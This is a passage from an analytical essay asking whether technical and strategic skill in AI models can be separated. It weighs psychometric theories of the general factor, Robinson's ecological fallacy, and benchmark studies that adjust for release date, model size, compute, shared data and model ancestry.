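where *K<sub>i</sub>* is the level it would reach without help, *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the amount of help it gets from each unit of ability *j*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and drew every *K* independently. With no help between abilities, the correlations were close to zero. With every *M* set to 0.05, they were close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well.

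The researchers also ran a simulation in which abilities did not help one another but the *K* values correlated at 0.5, as they might if one biological quality set them all. The abilities again correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model again fitted well. The researchers noted that the two explanations are statistically equivalent in this simple case.

The two versions differ greatly in what happens when strategic abilities are removed. *K* averaged 3 in these simulations, so with mutual help a typical ability settles at 12. Suppose that eight of the 16 abilities are strategic and a developer holds all eight at zero from the start. The eight technical abilities then settle at about 4.6, because each has lost the help of more than half of the other abilities. Getting them back to 12 would require raising *K* from 3 to 7.8. Separation is therefore possible, as in claim (d), but the developer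 must either accept much weaker technical abilities or raise *K* substantially. In the version with correlated *K* values and no mutual help, removing the strategic abilities leaves the technical ones unchanged. So separation can be much harder when a general factor comes from many separate abilities that help each other than when it comes from one underlying cause.

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguished between abilities that help people learn a skill and abilities that help them perform it. Short-term memory, for example, is essential while a person is learning a skill, but much less so once the skill has become automatic. They argued that this is why brain damage can impair one ability and spare others that normally correlate with it, which sampling theory has trouble explaining. If AI models learn in a similar way, removing strategic skill after training might reduce a model's technical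 skill less than preventing strategic skill from developing at all.

Neither theory has settled the matter for people. Mutualism suggests that the general factor should strengthen as children's abilities begin to interact. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found a weak rise up to about the age of ten, but much or all of it seemed to reflect differences in the number of tests each age group took. The study concluded that its results did not confirm mutualism, though it acknowledged important limitations. Van der Maas and colleagues had already shown that stronger mutual help makes the rise very short, so a weak rise does not rule out their theory. Sampling theory also has defenders, including Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

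### From differences between individuals to the structure of one

All of these theories try to explain why some people score higher than others, which is a different question from how one person's mind produces an answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that psychologists often confuse the two questions. A latent variable, such as a general factor, is a quantity that researchers infer from scores because they cannot measure it directly.

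Borsboom and colleagues imagined Einstein taking an intelligence test. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. An account of how he did it would include perception, memory and insight, but not "general intelligence" as a further step. The general factor describes how Einstein differs from other people who took the test. They wrote that a thousand replications of the same statistical result would not establish that the general factor played a causal role in his answers.

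They compared intelligence with height. It makes sense to say that Einstein could have reached a higher shelf if he had been taller, because we know how to make him taller. If we give him platform shoes, he can reach as high as someone who was already that tall. Making him taller has the same effect as replacing him with a taller person. Nobody has shown that the same is true of intelligence, and a study of differences between people cannot show it.

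A study that compares many subjects at one time can suggest a structure that most of them lack. Borsboom and colleagues described simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had a different internal structure. One person's abilities varied along a single dimension over time, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, one or two factors still fitted the data very well. Similarly, leaderboard scores could have one dominant factor even if technical and strategic skill were tightly linked in some AI models and independent in others.

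In 2004 Molenaar made the point more generally, using theorems from mathematics and physics about ergodic processes. A process is ergodic if following one individual for a long time gives the same statistics as looking at many individuals once. This requires every individual to obey the same rules, and those rules must not change over time. According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, an entry on a research methods website, Molenaar thought psychological processes were extremely unlikely to meet these conditions. Molenaar and Campbell (2009) concluded in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that analyses of differences between people rarely provide information about any one of them.

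Weinberger (2015), however, argued that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each subject. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this argument makes clear the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. For the general factor in AI, the corresponding assumption would be that moving one model from a lower to a higher position on the factor changes it in the same way that existing models at those two positions differ.

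Two skills can correlate positively across models even when each developer has to trade one off against the other. Suppose that one developer has 10 units of training and another has 100, and that each uses half on mathematics and half on bargaining. The second developer's model is better at both, so the skills correlate positively across developers. But each developer's total is fixed, so any unit it moves to mathematics comes out of bargaining.

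Following a single model through training would not settle the question either. Both scores would probably rise as training went on, so training would be a common cause that made them correlate whether or not one skill affected the other.

AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can train two copies of a model from the same starting point, change one thing in one of them, and compare the results. They can also ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts. Doing this with people would require brainwashing them between attempts, as Borsboom and colleagues noted. The assumption that individuals share a structure may also be safer for AI models than for people, since many models have similar designs, but researchers can test it by experiment instead of relying on it.

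### Robinson's census figures

Sociologists call a related mistake the ecological fallacy, which is to draw conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, demonstrated it with 1930 United States census data on about 97 million people aged ten or over. He calculated how strongly illiteracy correlated with being Black and with being born abroad, first for individuals, then for the percentages in each of the 48 states and in each of the Census Bureau's nine regions.

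| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Grouping people by region made a modest correlation between race and illiteracy look almost perfect, and it reversed the sign of the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the United States. Yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had tended to settle in places where the rest of the population could read.

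Robinson explained that this can happen because a state's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but not how many people were both. Many different individual correlations are therefore compatible with the same totals.

The parallel with AI models is inexact because Robinson's state figures were averages over millions of people, whereas a leaderboard gives both scores for each model. A correlation across models is therefore like his correlation across individuals. Someone would make the mistake Robinson described if they averaged the scores of each company's models, correlated the averages, and drew a conclusion about individual models.

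Inferring inseparability from a leaderboard involves a different error, which is using differences among existing models to predict how one model would respond to a change in its training. Even Robinson's correlation of 0.118 for individuals does not show whether an immigrant would have been able to read if he had been born in Ohio. In both cases, a correlation that is accurate for one comparison can be misleading for another, and can even have the wrong sign.

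### What confounding leaves open

The common-cause account shows that easy separation is compatible with a correlation of 0.81, but it does not prove that anyone can separate technical and strategic skill. It reached its conclusion by assuming that a developer could lower *v* to −3 without changing *u*. In the population that the equations describe, about 95% of models have a *v* between −0.9 and 0.9, and −3 is almost seven standard deviations below average. Existing models would provide no evidence about whether a developer can lower *v* that far, or about what would happen to technical skill along the way.

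The equations also don't specify whether *C* is something outside the model, such as money or compute, or a general capacity for search inside it, as Yudkowsky proposed. If it is that capacity, most of a model's technical skill would consist of something it could also use on people. Lowering *v* would still help, for example by keeping the model ignorant of human psychology, but a model with a large *C* might work out much of what it was missing.

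The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the skills are inseparable, and confounding does not turn them into evidence against it. How weak depends on how likely the correlations would be if the skills were separable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong correlations are 95% likely if the skills are inseparable, and 90% likely if they are separable but every large developer trains for both. Someone who started at 50% confidence in inseparability should then move to about 51%.

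A weak correlation would not prove that the two skills can be separated either. Almost everyone has one heart and one brain, so a survey would find next to no correlation between the number of hearts and the number of brains, but neither organ survives long without the other. Similarly, if all the models in a study had plenty of both skills, small differences in one skill might be unrelated to small differences in the other, even though no model could have one skill without the other.

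Whether the two skills can be separated may also depend on the level of skill. Perhaps a system with a technical score below 3 can have any amount of strategic skill, while a system above 3 reasons well enough to discover bargaining and deception for itself. Scores from models below 3 would not show whether this threshold exists. Or the skills might be separable only at higher levels, if a model needs human writing to learn to reason but can do without its knowledge of people once it reasons well.

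The thesis that technical and strategic skill are inseparable concerns technical skill above some level, so it is not refuted by a pocket calculator, which is better than any person at arithmetic and has no strategic skill. A system that could prove difficult theorems but could not bargain would refute the thesis for theorem-proving at that level. It would leave open whether the two skills can be separated in a system that can run a research programme. But defenders who never name the level can answer every counterexample by raising it, so the thesis is testable only if they specify in advance the level and kind of technical work they mean.

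### What the correlations are good for

Correlations across models support forecasts about new models trained in the usual way. If technical and strategic scores correlated at 0.81, a new model two standard deviations above average in technical skill would probably be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in strategic skill, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 2.8. The forecast does not depend on why the skills correlate, as long as the cause keeps operating. A company that saw a large jump in its new model's mathematics scores would therefore have good reason to test the model for deception before releasing it.

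The forecast is much less useful to someone deciding whether to build a system with technical skill alone, because that system would not be another model of the usual kind. The same limit applies to Robinson's data. In 1930, states with a higher share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates. Knowing a state's share of immigrants would therefore have improved a guess at its illiteracy rate, but bringing in more immigrants would not have reduced illiteracy.

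## Adjusting for training compute, model size and release date

If training compute raises technical and strategic scores through separate mechanisms, the two should be uncorrelated among models trained with the same compute. This is hard to check because many companies keep their training compute secret. Researchers have mostly adjusted for release date and number of parameters, which are easier to find out. The correlations between tests shrink after either adjustment, but most of the correlation remains. None of these tests measures strategic skill, so the results only concern how far scale explains the correlations among technical and general tests.

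### Release date

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute adjusted for release date in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The main analysis covers 19 models and five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For each test, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores over time. The slowest rise was 9 percentage points a year, on MMLU, and the fastest was 34, on MATH. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. Krakauer then replaced each score with its distance above or below the line. A model above the line on MATH is better at competition mathematics than its release date would suggest.

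These remainders still correlated positively for all ten pairs of tests. They would be unrelated if the tests correlated only because later models were better at everything. The first principal component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation was 0.71, against a published 0.82 before the adjustment, but the 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight tests. For five tests of nearly equal weight, a 90% share requires an average correlation of about 0.875, so the adjustment probably lowered the correlations by more than the published averages suggest.

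Krakauer also compared models from the same period, which is another way to limit the effect of release date. This analysis left out GPQA Diamond, which many older models had not been tested on.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
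| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

We can learn very little from the rows with three and four models, because even if the tests have nothing in common, the first component must capture at least half of the variation with three models and at least a third with four. The other two rows are more informative. When Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models at random, the first component's share stayed below 61% in 95% of shuffles with eight models, and below 64% with seven. The actual shares were 92% and 80%, so the tests were clearly correlated in both periods.

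Krakauer attributed the fall from 92% to 80%, and a similar fall on the five-test version, to developers starting to specialise. If that is right, the strength of the general factor depends partly on what developers are trying to do, and it could fall further. But release date may also explain some of the fall. The period with the 92% share lasted 13 months, long enough for MATH scores to rise by more than 30 points, while the later period lasted six months. Krakauer argued that release date cannot matter much within a period because each one lasts only a few months. Average scores on the five tests also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks there is less room for a good model to stand out. Chance could also account for much of the fall, since a correlation of 0.73 from seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96.

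Removing the first component, instead of the time trend, makes most of the correlations negative. The average correlation is then −0.24, almost exactly the −0.25 that the method itself produces, but Krakauer took the negative correlations as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another.

The pattern around that average may still be meaningful. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine problems. But these correlations describe only the 10% of the variation that the first component left over. When Krakauer removed the time trend and kept the general factor, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.47. Models that were good at school mathematics for their release date tended to be good at graduate-level science too, which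 is not what we would expect if developers had to give up much of one to get the other.

### Model size

In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns adjusted for parameter count in a much larger sample of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Kearns used their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier models had failed to beat the average person. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to parameter count, starting from the score that random guessing would produce. Parameter count explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

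Kearns then correlated the remainders, as Krakauer had done with release dates. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Larger models' tendency to do better across tasks therefore explains part of the pattern, but among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

The thesis makes the stronger claim that the general factor in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. To test the claim, Kearns built a statistical model in which parameter count feeds into each factor and scores follow S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

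The curves probably broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the curves but without parameter count, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding parameter count changed almost nothing. The factors can also correlate with one another, so some of what the tasks have in common may now appear in the correlations between the three factors instead of in a single one.

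Another of Kearns's experiments counts against the idea that the general factor is only parameter count. Kearns hid each task in turn and used a formula fitted to the weaker models to predict how the best ones would do on it. The average squared error was 3.56 when the predictions used parameter count alone and 1.47 when they used principal components of the other 18 tasks, which predicted better on all 19 tasks. A model's scores on other tests therefore contain information about its ability that its size does not. That information could still be about scale in a broader sense, since two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text.

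Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, but they kept the general factor and asked how it changes with size. They used a bifactor model, in which the answer to each question depends on two abilities. One is a general factor, *g*, which affects every question on every test. The other, *s*, affects only the questions on one test. The probability of a correct answer is

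*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ag* + *cs* − *b*)))

where *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* and *c* are the weights it gives to the two abilities. Suppose a science question has *a* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. A model with *g* = 1 and *s* = 0 has a 62% chance of answering correctly. A model with *g* = 0 and *s* = 1, which has a particular gift for that science test but only average general ability, has a 38% chance.

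Hardy and colleagues then estimated the slope of each factor, meaning how it changes when parameter count rises tenfold, adjusting for how developers had tuned the models and who had submitted them. They repeated this with many random selections of questions. The reliability in the table compares the slope with how much it varied between repetitions. It is close to 1 when the slope is stable and close to 0 when it is mostly noise.

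| Factor | What the test covers | Change per tenfold increase in size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All six tests | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | −0.05 | 0.05 |
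| IFEval | Following precise instructions | −0.08 | 0.39 |

The unit is roughly one standard deviation, so a rise of 1.05 would take a typical model above about 85% of the others. The factors for individual tests barely change with size, except the one for the knowledge test. Larger models do better on graduate-level science because they do better on nearly everything, and size adds little specific to science.

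Some of the individual factors depend strongly on other things. Models with a chat template, the format developers use when tuning a model to follow instructions, scored 1.82 higher on the factor for IFEval. A developer can therefore change how well a model follows instructions, relative to its general ability, without making it larger.

Hardy and colleagues calculated that, despite the slope of 1.05, size alone accounts for about 26% of the variation in scores once differences in test difficulty are set aside. This is close to the 29% that Ilić and Gignac's correlation implies. Hardy and colleagues warned against interpreting their results as causal, because the sample is unrepresentative and its labels are of unknown quality. They also noted that bifactor models of human test scores tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has checked whether the same happens with language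 models.

### Training compute

A model's training compute is usually estimated as six times its number of parameters (its size) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use as much compute as a large model trained on less.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used this estimate to study 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in the models' test scores, and the first three together captured about 97%.

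Within each family, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90% of its variation. The next two components also generally followed straight lines. Because a developer keeps most other things the same within a family, these trends are better evidence about the effect of compute than comparisons between unrelated models. They suggest that most scores rise together when a developer uses the same training method with more compute.

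The same compute produced better scores in some model families than in others, so Ruan and colleagues concluded that compute is not directly comparable across families. Their formula also allows families to differ in which abilities extra compute improves most.

A single model family is too small to show whether tests still correlate after adjusting for compute. With three models, fitting a straight line to each test's scores against compute leaves remainders that correlate at exactly 1 or −1, whatever the tests measure. Researchers could fit separate lines for each of many families and pool the remainders to get a useful answer. Ruan and colleagues instead used their lines to predict how larger models would perform.

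Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the broadest adjustment for compute across developers in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro depend on compute, release period and developer. Other things being equal, ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 40% to about 60%.

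Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among models from ten major developers. Release period accounted for 3% to 10%, depending on the sample. A third to a half of the variation was specific to individual models, even after accounting for developer. Among models from the major developers, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to perform as well as one at the 90th. On MATH Level 5 the figure was 186 times, and Mertens and colleagues suggested that some developers may have focused specifically on mathematics.

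Mertens and colleagues analysed each test separately, so their results show how strongly compute predicts each score, but not how much of the correlation between two scores it explains. A model that scores higher on MATH Level 5 than its compute predicts might also do so on MMLU-Pro, or it might have improved only at mathematics.

None of these studies reports a correlation between different tests after adjusting for estimated compute across developers. It should be possible to calculate one for technical tests, since many models have compute estimates and scores on the same two tests. To do the same for technical and strategic skill, researchers would also need strategic scores. The compute estimates would still usually leave out some of what went into a model. For example, a developer may train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the estimate for the small model would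 not include the larger model's compute.

### What an imperfect adjustment leaves behind

A correlation can remain after these adjustments simply because they used a poor measure of the common cause, so it need not come from something the skills share inside the model.

In the earlier common-cause example, technical and strategic scores correlate at 0.81 only because each correlates at 0.9 with the cause, and an exact adjustment for the cause removes the correlation. Suppose, though, that researchers have only a proxy, such as release date, which correlates at 0.8 with the cause and is related to the scores only through it. Each score then correlates with the proxy at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the partial correlation between the scores is

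(0.81 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.2916 / 0.4816 ≈ 0.61

Three quarters of the original correlation is still there, although the common cause explains all of it. A better proxy leaves less, but it has to be very good indeed before the correlation nearly disappears:

| Correlation between proxy and common cause | Correlation between scores after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
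| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Release date is unlikely to be a very good guide to a model's general ability. Krakauer's general factor runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scored 58, while Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scored 0. Developers also release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so models with the same release date can differ greatly in compute.

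Parameter count has different faults, since it leaves out both the amount of training text and improvements in training methods. Mertens and colleagues found that such improvements, shared across the field, had the same effect over their study period as multiplying compute by 7.5. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50. A recent model can therefore outperform a much larger, older one.

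We can calculate how strongly each proxy would have to correlate with a single common cause for that cause to explain the results. In Krakauer's data, adjusting for release date lowered the average correlation from about 0.875 to 0.71, which a common cause would produce if its correlation with release date were about 0.81. Release date should then explain about 57% of the variation in a typical test, which is within the 47% to 72% range that Krakauer found. In Kearns's data, adjusting for parameter count lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which requires a correlation of about 0.69 between parameter count and the common cause. Parameter count should then explain about 31% of the variation in a typical task, and the observed range was 12% to 52%. In both cases, one common cause and a mediocre proxy are enough to account for the results.

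But a direct link between the skills could produce similar figures, so they don't show that the common-cause account is true. In the earlier example where technical skill produces strategic skill, adjusting exactly for compute leaves a correlation of about 0.52, which is easy to distinguish from the zero that a common cause would leave. Adjusting for a proxy that correlates at 0.8 with compute would leave 0.69 under the direct link and 0.61 under the common cause, which are harder to tell apart.

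Researchers would need hundreds of models to tell 0.69 from 0.61 with confidence. They would also need to know how good their proxy was, because a common cause would leave a correlation of 0.68 if the proxy correlated with it at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Adding more models would make the estimated correlation more precise, but researchers still wouldn't know how much of the common cause the proxy had missed.

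### If scale builds one ability that serves both skills

The adjustments so far remove scale as a confounder. Someone who thinks technical and strategic skill cannot be separated could object that scale is what makes them inseparable.

Even if the partial correlation were exactly zero after adjusting for training compute, this would not refute the thesis that technical and strategic skill cannot be separated. If compute builds a general capacity that produces both skills, such as the capacity for search that Yudkowsky described, then adjusting for compute removes the link that the thesis is about. Similarly, a survey might find that lorries that climb hills well also pull heavy loads, and that the correlation disappears after adjusting for engine power. This would not show that a manufacturer could build a lorry that is excellent at hills and hopeless with loads, because the same engine does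 both jobs.

Hardy and colleagues' results fit this reading well. In larger models, the general factor is higher by a large and stable amount, while most of the specific factors differ little. If that pattern extends to strategic skill, a developer who builds a larger model to get better mathematics will get better strategy as well. Ruan and colleagues found that ordinary test scores predicted how well models did on tasks that need a long series of actions. Their formula, fitted to weaker models, accurately predicted GPT-4's performance.

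The same findings are compatible with technical and strategic skill relying on separate mechanisms, because more compute could improve both. Nearly all the models in these studies learned from broad collections of text, so those trained with more compute got more practice at almost everything. The slope of 1.05 describes an association with model size under those conditions. We cannot infer from it what would happen if a developer used additional compute to train a model only on mathematics and programming.

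General knowledge, the exception in the table, may matter here. MMLU-Pro's own factor rose by 0.52 with each tenfold increase in model size, on top of the rise in the general factor, perhaps because larger models can store more facts. Strategic skill depends partly on facts about people and institutions. A larger model whose training data left out these facts would have more room for them, but could learn only those it could work out from the rest of the data. How much strategic skill it would gain depends on how much it could work out, and we can't determine that from release dates or parameter counts.

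Technical and strategic scores could be correlated because both skills depend on the same underlying ability, or because models with more training learn more of each. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to keep the amount of training fixed and vary what the model learns from. If the skills share an underlying ability, a model trained only on technical material should still become a competent strategist, or at least need very little extra training to become one. If the correlation comes from the amount of training, the model's strategic skill should lag far behind.

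## Shared training data, common ancestry and developers' choices

Most general models learn from overlapping collections of web text, many are modified versions of the same few base models, and their developers compete for the same customers. All three factors can make scores on different benchmarks rise together, even among models trained with the same compute.

The public web contains technical material, such as lecture notes and bug reports, and strategic material, such as advice on asking for a pay rise, accounts of court cases and arguments between strangers. A developer who gets better at filtering out spam therefore trains the model better in both skills. Filtering improves the text without adding compute, so it could produce some of the correlation that would remain after a perfect adjustment for compute.

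Developers then add training for the skills their customers want. A company that can afford thousands of exercises in programming can usually afford them in customer service too, so the richest companies' models will tend to be good at both.

### The deep and contingent worlds

Burnham's 2025 Epoch AI article on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

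Technical and strategic scores could rise together because one ability governs both skills, or because developers choose to fund both. The scores would look alike in either case, since developers with bigger budgets would do better on almost every test. If one ability governs both skills, no developer can get technical skill without strategic skill. But if the scores rise together because of funding choices, a developer who wants only technical skill could leave out strategic skill by not funding it.

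Burnham thought AI had resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which suggests the contingent world. Early large language models suggest the deep world, because training them only to predict the next word of web text made them better at many language tasks than systems designed for those tasks.

The second example can also be explained by the choice of training data, since web text may have contained practice at each of those tasks. Training on one large collection of text may give a model many separate abilities at once. In that case, a developer who wanted to avoid strategic skill would have to change the text as well as skip the extra training.

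Burnham analyzed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. He kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, Burnham used the best one. Many scores were missing, so Burnham estimated them from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. These estimates follow the pattern of the known scores, so they may make the main component look stronger than it is.

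The first principal component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30 among the twelve benchmarks that contributed most, so the component is close to a simple average. Burnham compared the size of each component with the size expected from random data of the same shape. The first was clearly larger, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

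These seven benchmarks account for about 80% of the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
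| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague who looked at the list said the component corresponded to Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The mixture of positive and negative weights comes from the method, as do most of the negative correlations in Krakauer's study. The informative results are which benchmarks have positive weights and which have negative ones, and that one company's models stand out.

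Burnham counted this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar investment there. In a purely deep world, the work on programming should have improved their mathematics just as much. But the evidence is weak, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and much smaller than the first component. It is also of little use for judging strategic skill, since programming and mathematics are both technical.

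The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models were still better at software engineering than expected from their general scores. The gap in mathematics may be closing, as the mathematics scores of two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within one point of their general scores. This could be because Anthropic started investing in mathematics or because its work on other skills carried over.

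Burnham thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world. If one general ability were enough for every task, a company would have less reason to build separate practice environments for individual industries. But companies might pay for specialised data even if training on it also improved other skills.

To test the two readings, Burnham suggested finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions models have not seen in training, and checking whether it correlates with the general component. If the deep reading is right, it should correlate even though no developer trained for it. This test is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it. Burnham also suspected that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them.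 If so, the unusual tests that people hear about would make abilities look more separate than they are.

A strategic skill that nobody trains for would be well suited to testing whether technical and strategic skill can be separated. But a strong correlation between that skill and technical skill would still be hard to interpret, because models might have learned the strategic skill from web text.

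### Models with the same ancestors

Many leaderboard entries are modified versions of other models, like the near-copies that Ilić and Gignac removed. People make them by fine-tuning (training a model a little further), merging (combining the parameters of two or more models) or quantising (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory). Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the most popular model families.

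Suppose a leaderboard contains a hundred fine-tuned versions of a strong base model and a hundred of a weak one. Almost any two tests will correlate strongly across the 200 entries, but most of that correlation comes from a single comparison between the two base models.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. For an average score, this is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

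where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between two models from the same family. With 4,000 models in 20 families of 200, and *ρ* = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 40. The exact figure is different for a correlation between two tests, but the problem is the same.

Developers have trained far fewer open models from scratch than the leaderboards list. For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built a database of 92 models, which covers most of the major ones trained from scratch and released between 2019 and 2024 and leaves out fine-tuned and merged versions.

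Common ancestry doesn't explain away the general factor. Ruan and colleagues studied only base models, and their first component still captured nearly 80% of the variation. Ancestry mainly makes researchers too confident about details, such as whether there are one, two or three factors.

Models with different ancestors may not be fully independent either, because they may have learned the same mistakes from the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed on 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 13% that random choices would produce. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also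 agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If some models have undisclosed common origins, researchers can't fully correct for ancestry.

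Good models might also agree on wrong answers for other reasons. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement. The official answer to a question may also be wrong, in which case accurate models will agree on the right answer and the benchmark will count their agreement as a shared error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping web data as one cause. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because all three models' forecasts are compared with the same outcomes, their errors would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. For example, if half the events happened and the forecasts were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, the errors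 would correlate at 0.8. The reported correlations are therefore poor evidence that the models learned the same things.

### A causal model that adjusts for the base model

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treated the base model as a confound, a common cause of the scores of models fine-tuned from it. These models had the same pretraining, so their differences must come from what people did to them afterwards.

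The study started with the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Jin and colleagues identified the original base model for 3,360 of them, took the descendants of eight popular base models, and analysed each group of descendants separately. For five of the groups, the first three principal components described almost the same pattern. The descendants of the other three base models (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B) had noticeably different patterns. An analysis of the whole leaderboard therefore blends several structures into one, as in Molenaar's simulations of people.

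Jin and colleagues looked for causes by assuming that fine-tuning acts on a few hidden capabilities, which may then affect one another. Within each group, they used a standard method to separate the scores into statistically independent sources of variation. They then searched for three capabilities in an order where earlier ones can affect later ones but not the reverse. They required the link between capabilities and scores to be the same for every base model, but let the capabilities' effects on one another vary in strength. Two base models from Meta's Llama 3 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series fitted this description well.

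The first capability, general problem-solving, affected the second, instruction following, which in turn affected the third, advanced mathematics. A one-point rise in instruction following added more than half a point in mathematics in the Qwen models and about 0.3 points in the Llama models. The researchers suggested that a model needs to follow instructions to understand a problem and give its answer in the right format.

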